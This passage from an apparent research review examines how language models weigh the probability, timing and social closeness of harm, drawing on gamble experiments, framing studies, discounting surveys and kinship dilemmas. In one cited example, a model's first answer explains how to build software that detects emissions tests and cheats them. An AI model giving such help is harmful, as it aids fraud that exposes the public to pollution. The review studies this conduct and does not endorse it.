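| 1% | 10 | 0.040 | 40 |
| 2% | 20 | 0.062 | 62 |
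| 10% | 100 | 0.170 | 170 |
| 50% | 500 | 0.454 | 454 |
| 99% | 990 | 0.945 | 945 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

Halving the chance of harm from 2 to 1 percent halves the expected harm but lowers the weight by only 36 percent. Removing the remaining 1 percent chance counts as much as preventing 40 certain illnesses, which is four times the expected harm from that chance.

People can be far less sensitive to probability when an outcome frightens them. In 2001, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of getting a short, painful electric shock. The median price to avoid losing the money rose from $1 at a 1 percent chance to $18 at 99 percent, while the price to avoid the shock rose only from $7 to $10. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect and argues that when a bad outcome stirs strong feelings, people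 focus on it and largely overlook how unlikely it is.

### Gambles with money

Most of what researchers know about how models treat probability comes from gambles with money. Ross and colleagues measured models' certainty equivalents, the sure amounts they treat as equal to a gamble. Of nine models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo answered consistently enough to analyze. Neither distorted the probabilities of gains, but GPT-4 Turbo distorted the probabilities of losses more than people do, in the same direction. It was also less reliable than GPT-4 at judging losses and sometimes acted against its own stated strategy, so part of the distortion may be error. These models are long out of date, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model that handles chances of winning well will handle chances of harm equally well.

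Newer models mostly look closer to the expected-value rule, at least for gains. *Sparks of Rationality* found that a small Qwen3 model with its thinking mode on used stated chances of winning almost exactly as given. When a prompt told it to act afraid, the model gave little weight to even a high chance of winning and almost never gambled. In Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiment the fear came from the outcome itself, so the Qwen3 result doesn't show that a frightening harm would have the same effect on a model. Without any emotional prompt, the model strongly preferred a known 50 percent chance to an unknown one, and real harms seldom come with a known chance.

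Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models valued gambles at close to the average utility of the possible results. The same trend held when the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of each Democratic candidate winning, weighted by their chances. The average mismatch across gambles was smaller in models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge (a correlation of −0.68). This suggests that capable models can estimate probabilities themselves and use them, but the average could hide a large distortion in how models weigh rare outcomes.

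The most recent results come from *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026). In its basic gamble, the model chooses between a sure amount and an equal chance of 20 tokens or nothing. A model that follows expected value switches to the sure amount at around 10 tokens, which the method records as about 9.5. Among the full-size GPT models, the recorded switch point rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

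Some models were more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount it valued as much as the gamble, was 9.10 when it chose for itself and 7.98 when it chose for a human. Kimi K3's fell from 9.60 to 7.76, while GPT-5.6 Sol's stayed at 9.50 for every recipient. Five of the nine models distinguished between recipients, and each of the five was at least as cautious for a person as for any other recipient. In a separate test, four frontier models became more cautious as the sums grew. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5 percent of a gamble's average value for certainty when that value was $10, and about 15 percent when it was $10 million.

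All of these gambles had equal odds, which seriously limits this test. The human curve in the table gives a 50 percent chance a weight of 45 percent, so a model with the full human distortion would look almost undistorted. The distortion is much larger at 1 percent, where the curve is off by a factor of four.

### What a gamble leaves out

Unlike someone gambling with their own money, the factory manager who delays a repair keeps the savings while exposing people downstream to a risk they never agreed to. Risking a thousand people's health to save a little money therefore seems reckless even if the chance of illness is small, so a rating of how wrong the delay is might reasonably fall by less than half when that chance halves. Asking how much is worth spending to prevent the illness is a better test of whether judgments are proportional to probability.

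A cautious choice may also have little to do with probability. In one of Mikaelson and colleagues' more realistic stories, the model manages a pension fund for teachers and chooses between an investment with a steady return and one that returns either 12 percent or 2 percent a year, with equal chances. In one answer, Opus 5 calculated that the risky investment had the higher expected return but still rejected it, explaining that a shortfall would hurt retired teachers who had not consented to the gamble and could not easily recover. Models' explanations don't always give the real reasons for their choices, but in this one Opus 5 showed no sign of misreading the 50 percent chance and treated the bad outcome as worse than the percentages imply.

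### Stated odds of harm

No published study appears to have asked models how wrong an act in a moral story is while varying only the stated chance of harm, either as a number or in words such as "unlikely". This is a large gap, because such an experiment would be easy to run and would directly test whether probability affects the models' judgments.

The closest experiment, *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026), measures a decision about safety. Four models could launch a system, such as one for healthcare or fraud detection, call off the launch, or inspect the safety evidence first. The prompts varied the chance of a problem (10, 40 or 70 percent), its severity and the penalty for inspecting. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and calling it off earned nothing.

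Raising the chance of a problem from 10 to 70 percent increased the inspection rate by 14 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 21 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13 for o3. Claude Opus 4.8 inspected nearly every time at either probability. Severity had a much larger effect. For example, o3 inspected in 15 percent of runs when the possible problem was negligible and in 89 percent when it was severe. Tafveez concludes that probability influences these models only weakly, even though they almost always explain their choices with expected-value reasoning.

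The payoffs make that conclusion less secure than it sounds. Suppose a problem would certainly make the launch fail, and inspecting would certainly reveal it in time to call the launch off. If the chance of a problem is p and inspecting costs c points, inspecting gains 150p − c points on average:

| Chance of a problem | Cost 0 | Cost 10 | Cost 30 | Cost 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 5 | −15 | −45 |
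| 40% | 60 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| 70% | 105 | 95 | 75 | 45 |

A model that maximized points would inspect at two of the four costs when the chance of a problem is 10 percent and at all four when it is 70 percent, an increase of 50 percentage points in its inspection rate. But a negligible problem, described in the prompt as a documentation error that affects nobody, gives no reason to inspect at any probability. If only the two more severe levels would make a launch fail, the expected increase across all cases is about 25 percentage points, not far above Sonnet's 21. The same calculation predicts a much larger effect for severity, so much of the difference between the effects of severity and probability could come from the experiment's design.

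A follow-up changed one detail at a time in cases where the model had skipped the inspection. Raising the chance of a problem to 70 percent reversed the decision in 9 percent of cases for o3, 19 percent for GPT-5.5, 30 percent for Sonnet and 66 percent for Opus. More than 90 percent of Sonnet's new explanations mentioned the higher chance, so it had usually detected the change. But models mostly skipped inspections when the possible problem was mild, and skipping can still be reasonable when a harmless error is 70 percent likely. The low reversal rates would be much stronger evidence that models neglect probability if they came only from severe cases. o3 also inspected slightly less often at 70 percent than at 40 percent, which is harder to justify.

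*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes likelihood without using numbers. In one scene, a healthy cat jumps from a table onto a thick carpet just as a porcelain cup slips toward a tiled floor, and there is time to deal with only one. The cup will almost certainly break, and the cat will almost certainly be fine. One model still chose the subject at little risk, such as the cat, in 79 percent of its decisions. On a stricter measure that combined four answers to each scene, nine models made this choice in 14 to 85 percent of scenes, while four human raters never did.

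The models could evidently tell which things were fragile, since every model chose the more vulnerable object in at least 85 percent of cases when a rubber ball replaced the cat. Choosing the cat over the cup therefore looks like probability neglect, with the presence of a living creature outweighing the fact that it is in almost no danger. An injured cat matters far more than a broken cup, so even a small risk to the cat might justify the choice, but this argument is weak for a cat jumping half a meter onto carpet. A version of the test with stated odds would show how small the risk must be before a model chooses the cup.

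When a harm could happen whatever the person does, the relevant figure is how much the act adds to the probability. If the valve has a 90 percent chance of failing before anyone could replace it, and delay raises this to 95 percent, the delay adds 5 percentage points, or 50 expected illnesses out of 1,000. Nie and colleagues compared stories in which the harm was avoidable with stories in which it was inevitable. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first version of Claude found harmful acts much more permissible when the harm was inevitable than the other models did. People also tend to judge such acts less harshly. The models date from 2023, and the harm in each story was either avoidable or inevitable, so the results can't show whether a judgment changes as the added risk goes from 5 points to 50.

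### The same odds in different words

A model's choice can change a lot even when the probability stays the same. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) used four scenarios, including a classic one about an outbreak that threatens 600 people. One program is certain to save 200 of them, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone but otherwise saves nobody. The alternative wording describes the first program as letting 400 people die.

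Across the four scenarios, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option every time when the wording described what would be saved, but in only 38 percent of runs when it described what would be lost. This gap between the two wordings ranged from 27 to 79 percentage points across the six models. When the models could read up to four short notes about the options, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the notes counted against the gamble, so GPT-4.1's gap may have shrunk partly because the model had new reasons to choose the safe option.

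These were older models answering without a thinking mode. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared 20 models and found that conversational models responded to this kind of wording while reasoning models, in the settings it tested, did not. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that, in high-stakes advice, stating the same probability as a gain rather than a loss changed the type of recommendation in about a third of matched sets of prompts. Most of those changes were to or from an uncertain answer, and few were direct reversals.

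An experiment on the probability of harm has to vary the probability without changing the rest of the wording. If one version gives a 10 percent chance that people fall ill and another gives a 50 percent chance that everyone stays healthy, a change in the model's answer could come from either the number or the framing.

### Refusals and likelihood

*Expected Harm* (2026) found that models refused more strongly when a threat was less likely to be carried out. Under the expected-harm standard, models should do the opposite when threats are equal in size.

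Training may give models little practice in weighing the likelihood of harm. According to *TAP* (2026), which proposes a way to train AI agents to avoid rare harms, the requests in standard safety training are themselves harmful, so harm occurs in every example. In the paper's worked example, an agent can act at once or check first. Acting has a 10 percent chance of a harm that reduces reward by 1.5 units, and checking always reduces it by 0.3. The average loss from acting is only 0.15, so training that maximizes average reward favors acting. A user who especially dislikes large losses might consider the same risk as bad as a certain loss of 0.53 and want the agent to check. If the harm were certain, the loss from acting would be 1.5 by either calculation, and both would favor checking.

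A model could therefore do well on such training by learning which topics are harmful, without learning how likely the harm is. This could explain refusals that ignore likelihood, but not why refusals would be stronger for less likely threats, unless those threats also sound more alarming.

### Estimating a probability and giving it weight

A model may treat a lightly worn valve and a badly corroded one alike because it doesn't predict that the corroded one is more likely to burst, or because it predicts this but the prediction doesn't affect its judgment of harm. Better information would help only with the first failure.

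Understanding probability words is probably not the main obstacle to judging how likely a harm is. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to turn 11 expressions into numbers. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do but gave somewhat higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 percent for models and 37 percent for people. However, the study presented each expression on its own. The paper cites earlier work by Belem and colleagues in which models gave the same expression a higher number when they judged the statement attached to it to be true. Models might therefore give "unlikely" a different number when it describes a poisoning in a vivid story.

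A model's predictions may not reflect even a clearly stated probability. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) found that older models generally assigned a higher likelihood to whichever of two outcomes was mentioned first, despite being told that both were equally likely.

A test could separate these failures with three questions, each in a fresh conversation. The first describes the valve's condition and asks for the chance that it fails. The second gives the same description but asks how many days of production would be worth losing to remove the risk. The third asks for the number of days again, this time with the true chance stated. Suppose the true chances are 1 percent for the worn valve and 10 percent for the corroded one. These invented answers show what each kind of model would produce:

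| | Estimated chances | Days, chance not stated | Days, chance stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't estimate the chance | 5% and 5% | 5 and 5 | 1 and 10 |
| Gives the chance no weight | 1% and 10% | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Uses a chance only when told it | 1% and 10% | 5 and 5 | 1 and 10 |
| Estimates and uses the chance | 1% and 10% | 1 and 10 | 1 and 10 |

The number of people at risk should be the same throughout. If the model had to choose between a risk to 1,000 people and a smaller number of certain illnesses, its choice would also depend on how it weighs the number of victims. For instance, if the badness it assigns to a harm grows with the square root of the number of victims, it will treat a 50 percent chance of 1,000 illnesses as equal to 250 certain ones, even though it weighs the probability correctly.

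The third-row model's problem is the hardest to notice, because the model passes both the test where it estimates the probability of harm and the test where the probability is stated. It fails only in ordinary use, where people describe a situation and rarely give a probability. Asking it to estimate the probability before it gives advice might fix this.

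## The delay before harm occurs

Discounting a harm means giving it less weight only because it comes later, even if it is just as certain and just as bad. A model that gives less weight to a later harm because someone may fix a faulty valve first is adjusting for probability, not discounting.

### Discount curves

Exponential discounting takes the same percentage off a harm's weight for each year of delay. If a present harm has a weight of 1 and the discount rate is r, a harm t years away has

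weight = 1 / (1 + r)^t

Even at a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a harm 50 years away has a weight of 1/1.03^50, or about 0.23, so 1,000 illnesses in 50 years count as much as 228 today. Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) points out that, with 25 years between generations, a 3 percent rate gives the lifetime welfare of people over 50 twice the weight of their children's and four times the weight of their grandchildren's.

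Hyperbolic discounting uses a different formula:

weight = 1 / (1 + kt)

Here k controls how steeply the weight falls. The weight drops quickly at first and then more and more slowly. If k is 0.0677, the two curves agree at 50 years but differ at every other delay:

| Delay before 1,000 people fall ill | Equivalent illnesses today, exponential (3% a year) | Equivalent illnesses today, hyperbolic (k = 0.0677) |
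|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 971 | 937 |
| 10 years | 744 | 596 |
| 50 years | 228 | 228 |
| 100 years | 52 | 129 |
| 200 years | 3 | 69 |

A hyperbolic curve can make a preference reverse as time passes. *Who Are I* (2021) gives an example from the economist Richard Thaler, in which some people would rather have one apple today than two tomorrow, but very few would rather have one apple in a year than two in a year and a day.

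The same thing can happen with harm. Suppose the factory can afford to fix only one of two valves. The first will make 100 people ill in 30 years, and the second will make 150 people ill in 40 years. On the hyperbolic curve in the table, these harms count as much as 33 and 40 present illnesses, so the manager plans to fix the second valve. Thirty years later, when the first leak is about to happen, they count as much as 100 and 89, and the manager would rather fix the first. The manager's preference switches about five years before the first leak. On the exponential curve, the second harm always counts for more, because the extra ten years always reduce its weight by the same 26 percent.

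*Temptation* (2024) also describes a hybrid, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies every future weight on an exponential curve by an extra factor, β. If β is 0.7, any future harm immediately loses 30 percent of its weight, then only the usual percentage for each year of delay. Someone who discounts this way gives present harms special weight but sees little difference between a harm ten years away and one eleven years away.

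### How people weigh later deaths

The best-known evidence on people comes from surveys of about 3,000 American households by Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*. In one version, pollution would kill 100 people this year and 200 people 25 years from now. The government could afford only one of two equally expensive programs, which would save either the 100 or the 200. By varying the numbers and the delay, the researchers estimated how many later lives the median respondent considered equal to one life saved today. The last column fits the hyperbolic formula to each answer:

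| Delay | Later lives equal to one today | Exponential rate (continuously compounded) | Hyperbolic k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% | 0.26 |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.2% | 0.20 |
| 100 years | 45 | 3.8% | 0.44 |

No single exponential rate fits these answers, because the rate for 5 years is more than four times the rate for 100 years. The hyperbolic k varies less, by a factor of about two. Different people answered for different delays, so the comparison is rough.

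People's answers also varied widely. Forty-seven percent preferred saving 100 people today to saving 7,000 people 100 years from now. At every delay, about 10 percent chose the later program even when it saved fewer people.

Many respondents weren't discounting in the strict sense. In one of the surveys, researchers asked people who had always chosen to save lives today why they had done so. About 31 percent said technological progress would provide ways to save people in the future, and 15 percent said the future is uncertain. Both reasons concern whether the later deaths will happen or whether the program will be needed to prevent them. Another 32 percent said people should live day by day, which is closer to a preference for the present.

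This makes the results sensitive to wording. Frederick (2003), in *Measuring intergenerational time preference*, gave 401 people several versions of such questions and found that the apparent discount rate depended heavily on the version. The wordings differ in whether they bring uncertainty to mind. On many versions, respondents showed no preference for present generations over future ones. A model that gives equal weight to deaths now and in a century could therefore look unusually impartial compared with Cropper and colleagues' respondents, but ordinary compared with many of Frederick's.

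Estimates of the discount rates people apply in their own choices also vary widely. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) cites a mean rate of about 33 percent a year, with great uncertainty, and reports that people tend to be less patient about health than about money. At that rate, 1,000 illnesses 50 years from now would count for less than a thousandth of one illness today. Hardly anyone would defend judging pollution that way, so a rate from personal choices is a poor guide to how people judge harm to others in the distant future.

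### Why a discount rate for money is not a discount rate for harm

People can invest money they receive early. At 3 percent interest, $1,000 grows to $4,384 in 50 years, so someone who chooses $1,000 now over $2,000 in 50 years may be choosing the option that leaves them with more money. A promised payment might also never arrive, or the person might need the money now. These reasons don't make an illness in 50 years less painful than one today.

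*Valuing future life and future lives* (Frederick, 2006) separates two things that people call discounting. One is giving less weight to a future outcome because it will do less good or harm when it comes, for reasons such as interest or the risk of non-payment. The other is giving less weight to the good or harm itself because it is in the future. Frederick also distinguishes between discounting one's own future and discounting other people's. A smoker who ignores a cancer risk 30 years away is trading off parts of one life, but a factory manager who ignores the same risk to people downstream is trading their health for the factory's savings.

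One argument for discounting lives at the same rate as money, which Cropper and colleagues attribute to Keeler and Cretin, is that a government would otherwise put off saving lives forever. If a million dollars always saves one life, the government could invest the money at 3 percent, wait ten years and save 1.34 lives. If it discounts costs but counts all lives equally, waiting always looks better. The problem is real for regulators. Resources for the Future's *Discounting human lives* noted that they routinely discounted the future costs of health rules but not the future lives saved. But the argument is about when to spend money that can earn interest. It doesn't show that a death in 2076 is less bad than a death today, and it has little bearing on whether to help someone cause a death.

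Even for money, a choice between an earlier and a later payment is a doubtful measure of patience. *Measuring Time Preferences* explains that the method assumes people consume each payment as soon as they receive it, which few people do. A language model doesn't consume payments at all, so it is even less clear what its choice measures.

### Models choosing between money now and money later

All the direct evidence on how language models weigh time comes from studies of choices about money or tokens that stand in for money. None of these studies varied the timing of a harm.

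Mazeika and colleagues, who also estimated the utilities and exchange rates for lives, came closest to a general measure of values. They had models choose between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the amount that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that amount were $2,000 at 12 months, for example, money a year away would have a weight of 0.5. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's weights closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Larger models generally fitted the hyperbolic curve better.

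Mazeika and colleagues conclude from the long tail of a hyperbolic curve that larger models place considerable weight on future value, but the curve's shape alone can't establish that. In the table of 1,000 illnesses, the hyperbolic curve gives less weight than the exponential one to every harm less than 50 years away, and the experiment stopped at five years. The weight on future value depends on how steep a model's curve is and whether it keeps the same shape over decades. The main analysis also left out models whose choices produced no consistent curve.

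Such models may be common. *Sparks of Rationality* offered models sums of roughly $25 to $85 and checked whether they became more willing to wait as the reward for waiting grew, and less willing as the delay grew. Most models, including several with a thinking mode, didn't reliably show this pattern. A discount rate could still be fitted to these models' answers, but the answers don't follow any discount curve.

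Telling a model to think ahead does not reliably make it give more weight to the future. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented and then offered choices such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. They compared the discount factors (the weights on later rewards that the models' choices implied) under the two instructions. The largest possible difference was 0.33, and only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to it. Some models, including GPT-4o, discounted the future more when told to be future-oriented.

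The format may explain part of this failure. Each model received up to eight choices and had to return only the number of the first question where it would switch to the later payment. A model that can't reason before answering has to make all the comparisons at once, and the two successful models were both reasoning models. Giving up a cent to avoid waiting a few weeks is also hardly short-sighted. These results are a reason to test whether telling a model to "consider the long term" changes its advice, but they don't show how the instruction would affect advice about pollution.

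Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, studied the internal activity of a small model, Qwen3-4B. They trained simple classifiers to read the model's preference for sooner or later from this activity, and swapped activity between prompts to see which parts changed its choice. Several methods pointed to the upper half of the model's layers, the successive stages through which it processes text. In those layers, time spans from seconds to centuries formed ordered groups. In the few tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply, this detailed information was reduced to a two-way preference for sooner or later.

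The researchers could also push the model's preference toward long-term or short-term answers by adding a pattern to its internal activity. In the best setting, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one by about 3.4, but stronger pushes made the text worse.

The model could register how far away something was, but it didn't always use that information well. In another test, Qwen chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time, but Qwen chose the larger one about half the time, depending mostly on the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only the Claude models and frontier models such as GPT-5.4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in 95 to 100 percent of cases. The smaller Claude models apparently did so with a simple rule that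 failed at longer time spans. By analogy, a small model might register that a poisoning is 50 years away without the delay affecting its judgment in any sensible way.

On a standard questionnaire about money, the models that Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested were several times more patient than people. The models' discount rate (k) was below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. At these rates, a delayed payment loses half its value after more than 200 days for the models and about 77 days for people. Reasoning in writing made the 4-billion-parameter model less patient but made an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

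Older models were usually less patient than people. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 22 languages. GPT-3.5 chose the later reward no more often when the interest rate rose from 5 to 200 percent a year. GPT-4 chose it more often at higher interest rates, but its answers implied a discount rate above 100 percent a year in every language, while human studies with similar delays had found rates below that. When GPT-4 explained its reasoning first, it chose the later reward in 34.5 percent of cases instead of 16 percent. Its explanations mentioned risk, other investments and urgent needs, which are good reasons to want money early but mostly don't apply to harm.

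A year later, Ross and colleagues tested nine models. The three that passed a basic competence test discounted $1,000 more steeply than people did, over delays of up to 50 years. They noted that a rational discount rate for money depends on interest rates, so no single discount rate is correct. The contrast with the patient models of 2026 could reflect changes in the models or differences in the questions. No study has run the same test on both generations.

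### Pollution and other slow harms

Environmental questions come closer to testing judgments of delayed harm, but they also involve many things besides delay. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) gave 31 models 17 questions from a German survey of environmental attitudes, including one about concern for the conditions left to future generations. Nineteen models scored above the average German on both of the study's scales, emotional concern and beliefs about the environment. But a high total score doesn't show how a model would answer the question about future generations, and a model can express concern without having to give anything up.

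The same study asked models what a ton of carbon dioxide costs society and what it should cost to emit one. Most answers fell between 50 and 200 euros. The German Environment Agency estimated the damage at 300 euros, using a 1 percent rate of time preference. A higher discount rate would lower such an estimate considerably, because a euro of damage in 100 years counts for 37 cents at 1 percent and only 5 cents at 3 percent. The models' low answers could therefore reflect discounting, but they could equally come from the price of European emission permits, which averaged about 73 euros in 2025 and appears in far more text than any damage estimate. Asking models for the damage in each decade, and then for a total in today's money, would distinguish between the two explanations.

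The closest work on requests with slow consequences is *Beyond Reactive Safety* by Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 100 prompts that look harmless but could lead to harm if someone followed a model's advice, and human annotators checked the prompts. In their method, a model predicts a chain of events that could follow from its answer and labels each event's likelihood, severity and timing (days, months or years). The model then describes how the events would affect particular groups and revises its answer. This improved detection of indirectly harmful prompts by more than 20 percent.

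One example resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, with the names and dates removed. An engineer asked for software that would detect an emissions test and temporarily adjust the engine to pass it. The model's first answer explained how to build it. After predicting the consequences, the model strongly advised against it. But the predicted events that Sun and colleagues report were investigations and public outcry, and they say the second answer highlighted legal and reputational risks. The model may have changed its advice mainly because the company could get caught, rather than because people would breathe the exhaust for years.

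Sun and colleagues blame the original failure on training feedback that rewards answers for how safe they look right away. *Position* (2026), a paper on models and users' well-being, makes a similar argument about tests. A rater who sees one conversation can't see a user's dependence on the model build up over weeks, so neither training nor testing penalizes it much. Models could plausibly become insensitive to slow harms this way, including harms they cause themselves, but neither paper tests this by comparing how models judge a fast harm and an equally bad slow one.

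Safety training data may not help models judge delayed harm either. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a dataset of a widely used kind in which people label answers for safety, grades environmental damage as minor, moderate or severe. Minor greenhouse gas emissions get the lowest grade, local water pollution from a factory the middle one, and widespread pollution the highest. These grades depend on how far the damage extends, so a model could learn them perfectly without learning how to treat damage that arrives in 50 years. *FLAMES* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a Chinese-language benchmark, covers environmental norms as one part of morality but doesn't vary the delay before harm.

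### A test of delay alone

Researchers don't appear to have asked models to judge the same harm when it occurs now, in a decade or to a future generation. They also don't seem to have varied only the delay before harm in a request that a model might refuse. Both experiments would take little effort. For example, solvent in the factory story could seep through the soil and reach the drinking water next week, in 10 years or in 60 years, and make 1,000 people ill in each case.

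The prompt would have to rule out the reasons respondents gave Cropper and colleagues for preferring the present. It should specify that nobody will clean up the solvent first, that no better treatment will exist and that the illness is certain. Otherwise, a model that rates the later harm as less serious may be sensibly guessing that technology will prevent or treat it.

The victims' ages matter as well. If people drink the solvent today and fall ill in 40 years, they will be 40 years older by then and will lose fewer years of life. Cropper and colleagues found that the median respondent considered saving one 20-year-old equal to saving seven or eight 60-year-olds, so a model that weighs age could easily appear to be discounting delayed harm. Delaying the exposure instead of the illness keeps the ages the same, but the later victims may not have been born yet. A researcher could run both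 versions to find out whether a model responds to the delay itself or to whether the victims already exist.

A model's choices between preventing harm now and preventing it later would reveal its discount rate. If it is indifferent between preventing one illness now and 4.4 illnesses in 50 years, its rate is 3 percent a year. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) offers the same pair of rewards once in the near future and once much later, and researchers could adapt this design to look for preference reversals. The model would choose between preventing 100 illnesses now and 150 in ten years, and then between preventing 100 in 30 years and 150 in 40. A model that picks the 100 in the first case and the 150 in the second would reverse its advice on the second choice once 30 years had passed.

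## Social and geographical closeness

Closeness to the victim can make people take a harm more seriously, while closeness to the person responsible can make them excuse it. Suppose a worker at the factory learns that the manager is hiding the corroded valve from the inspector. The worker has an extra reason to report it if their brother drinks from the stream, but a reason to keep quiet if the manager is their brother.

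People can be socially close but physically far away, like a brother on another continent, or physically close but socially distant, like strangers across the road. Experiments on language models mostly vary family ties or nationality, and they change physical distance only when they change nationality.

### What people do

People tend to favor those they are close to, whether victims or offenders. Raiyan cites a 2007 study by Kogut and Ritov in which a single identified victim attracted extra help only when the victim belonged to the donor's own group. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* cites research by West and colleagues (2023) in which witnesses reported serious crimes more often than minor ones, but reported people close to them less often than strangers. It also cites Waytz and colleagues (2013), who identified loyalty as a main reason for staying silent.

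Research on people gives less guidance about physical distance. Kusyk and Schwartz found only a weak link between proximity of any kind and people's ethical decisions, and Calderon and colleagues found that physical distance hardly affects how abstractly people think. So we can't clearly predict from human behavior how a model should respond to physical distance alone.

### Breaking a rule for a relative

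Sauter and Schirmer tested closeness to the victim with the dataset Contextual MoralChoice. They started from 680 ambiguous dilemmas, each challenging one of the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten moral rules, such as "Do not kill". GPT-4o then wrote new versions, and the researchers removed unnatural ones. This left 302 original dilemmas, with 269 versions that stress outcomes, 138 that stress suffering and 178 that stress kinship.

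In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The kinship version replaces the hostages with "your family". Other versions might stress suffering by mentioning terrified screams, or outcomes by mentioning the prevention of a greater loss of life.

The researchers call the change in the probability of breaking the rule the contextual preference shift. It was positive for nearly all 22 models and mostly between 0.05 and 0.15. On average, stressing outcomes had the largest effect, followed by suffering and then kinship. Some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, responded more to suffering and kinship than to outcomes.

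In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually followed the rule. When details were added, these strict models shifted by about as many percentage points as undecided ones. If one model breaks the rule for strangers in 10 percent of runs and another does so in 50 percent, the typical pattern would put them at roughly 20 and 60 percent for family. A test that uses only strangers would therefore reveal little about how a model responds to closeness.

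However, every new version gave the model a reason to break the rule. The study did not test irrelevant additions, and Shaw and colleagues found that adding almost any kind of text can change a model's answer. It also did not test versions in which closeness was a reason to keep the rule. If the gang's leader were the decision-maker's brother, a model that gives weight to kinship should become less willing to kill him, while a model that is merely swayed by dramatic details might become more willing.

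### Agreement on the dilemma and agreement on the shift

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, showing each person only one version of a given dilemma. The average shifts were 0.122 for kinship, 0.105 for suffering and 0.083 for outcomes, which is the reverse of the models' order.

That order is tentative. If everyone judged all 20 dilemmas and the four versions were equally common, about 33 people saw each version. The standard error of the shift for a single dilemma could then be as high as

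√(0.25/33 + 0.25/33) ≈ 0.12

which is as large as the average kinship shift. Averaging over 20 dilemmas reduces it to about 0.03. That is small enough to show that kinship matters to people, but too large to be confident that it matters more than outcomes.

A model can agree with people about the original dilemmas and still respond differently to closeness, because agreement depends on where its answers start and the shift depends on how far they move. These invented figures show the probability of breaking the rule, first for a stranger and then for a relative:

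| Dilemma | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggle medicine | 50% → 70% | 50% → 50% | 10% → 30% |
| Lie to an employer | 30% → 40% | 30% → 40% | 70% → 80% |
| Kill a gang leader | 20% → 20% | 20% → 40% | 60% → 60% |

Model A's judgments match people's exactly on the original dilemmas, but they change most where people's judgments change least. Model B's initial judgments differ greatly from people's on every dilemma, but they then change exactly as people's do.

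The real models showed a milder form of this mismatch. A model agreed with people on an original dilemma if both answers fell in the same category, which could be rule-breaking, ambiguous or rule-following. Agreement on the shifts was measured by a rank correlation across dilemmas, where 1 means that the model and people shift most on the same dilemmas and 0 means no relationship. GPT-4o Mini agreed with people on 65 percent of the originals, but its correlation for kinship was only 0.28. Llama 3.1 70B agreed on 45 percent but had a higher correlation, 0.43. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 50 percent and had a correlation of 0.09.

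Noise in the survey probably lowered all these correlations. If people's shift on a single dilemma is uncertain by 0.12, even a model that responded exactly as people do would not correlate perfectly with the survey. The results therefore justify testing the two kinds of agreement separately, but 20 dilemmas are too few to rank models by how closely their response to kinship matches people's.

### Turning the response up or down

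Sauter and Schirmer could also control these shifts in one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by editing its internal activity as it read a dilemma. This method is called activation steering. They recorded the activity h at one layer at the end of each original dilemma and each new version, then averaged the differences:

s = Σ wᵢ (hᵢ,new − hᵢ,original) / Σ wᵢ

The weight wᵢ is the increase in the probability of breaking the rule in dilemma i, or zero if the probability didn't increase. The result, s, is a pattern of activity associated with the added detail. The researchers built one pattern each for outcomes, suffering and kinship, using 106 dilemmas per pattern, and tested each on 32 others.

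Adding the pattern, multiplied by up to five, increased the model's shift toward breaking the rule, and subtracting it eliminated the shift and then reversed it. At full strength, steering amplified all three kinds of shift more than an instruction to emphasize the detail did. Scores on tests of general knowledge, language and ethics fell by 1 to 3 percentage points.

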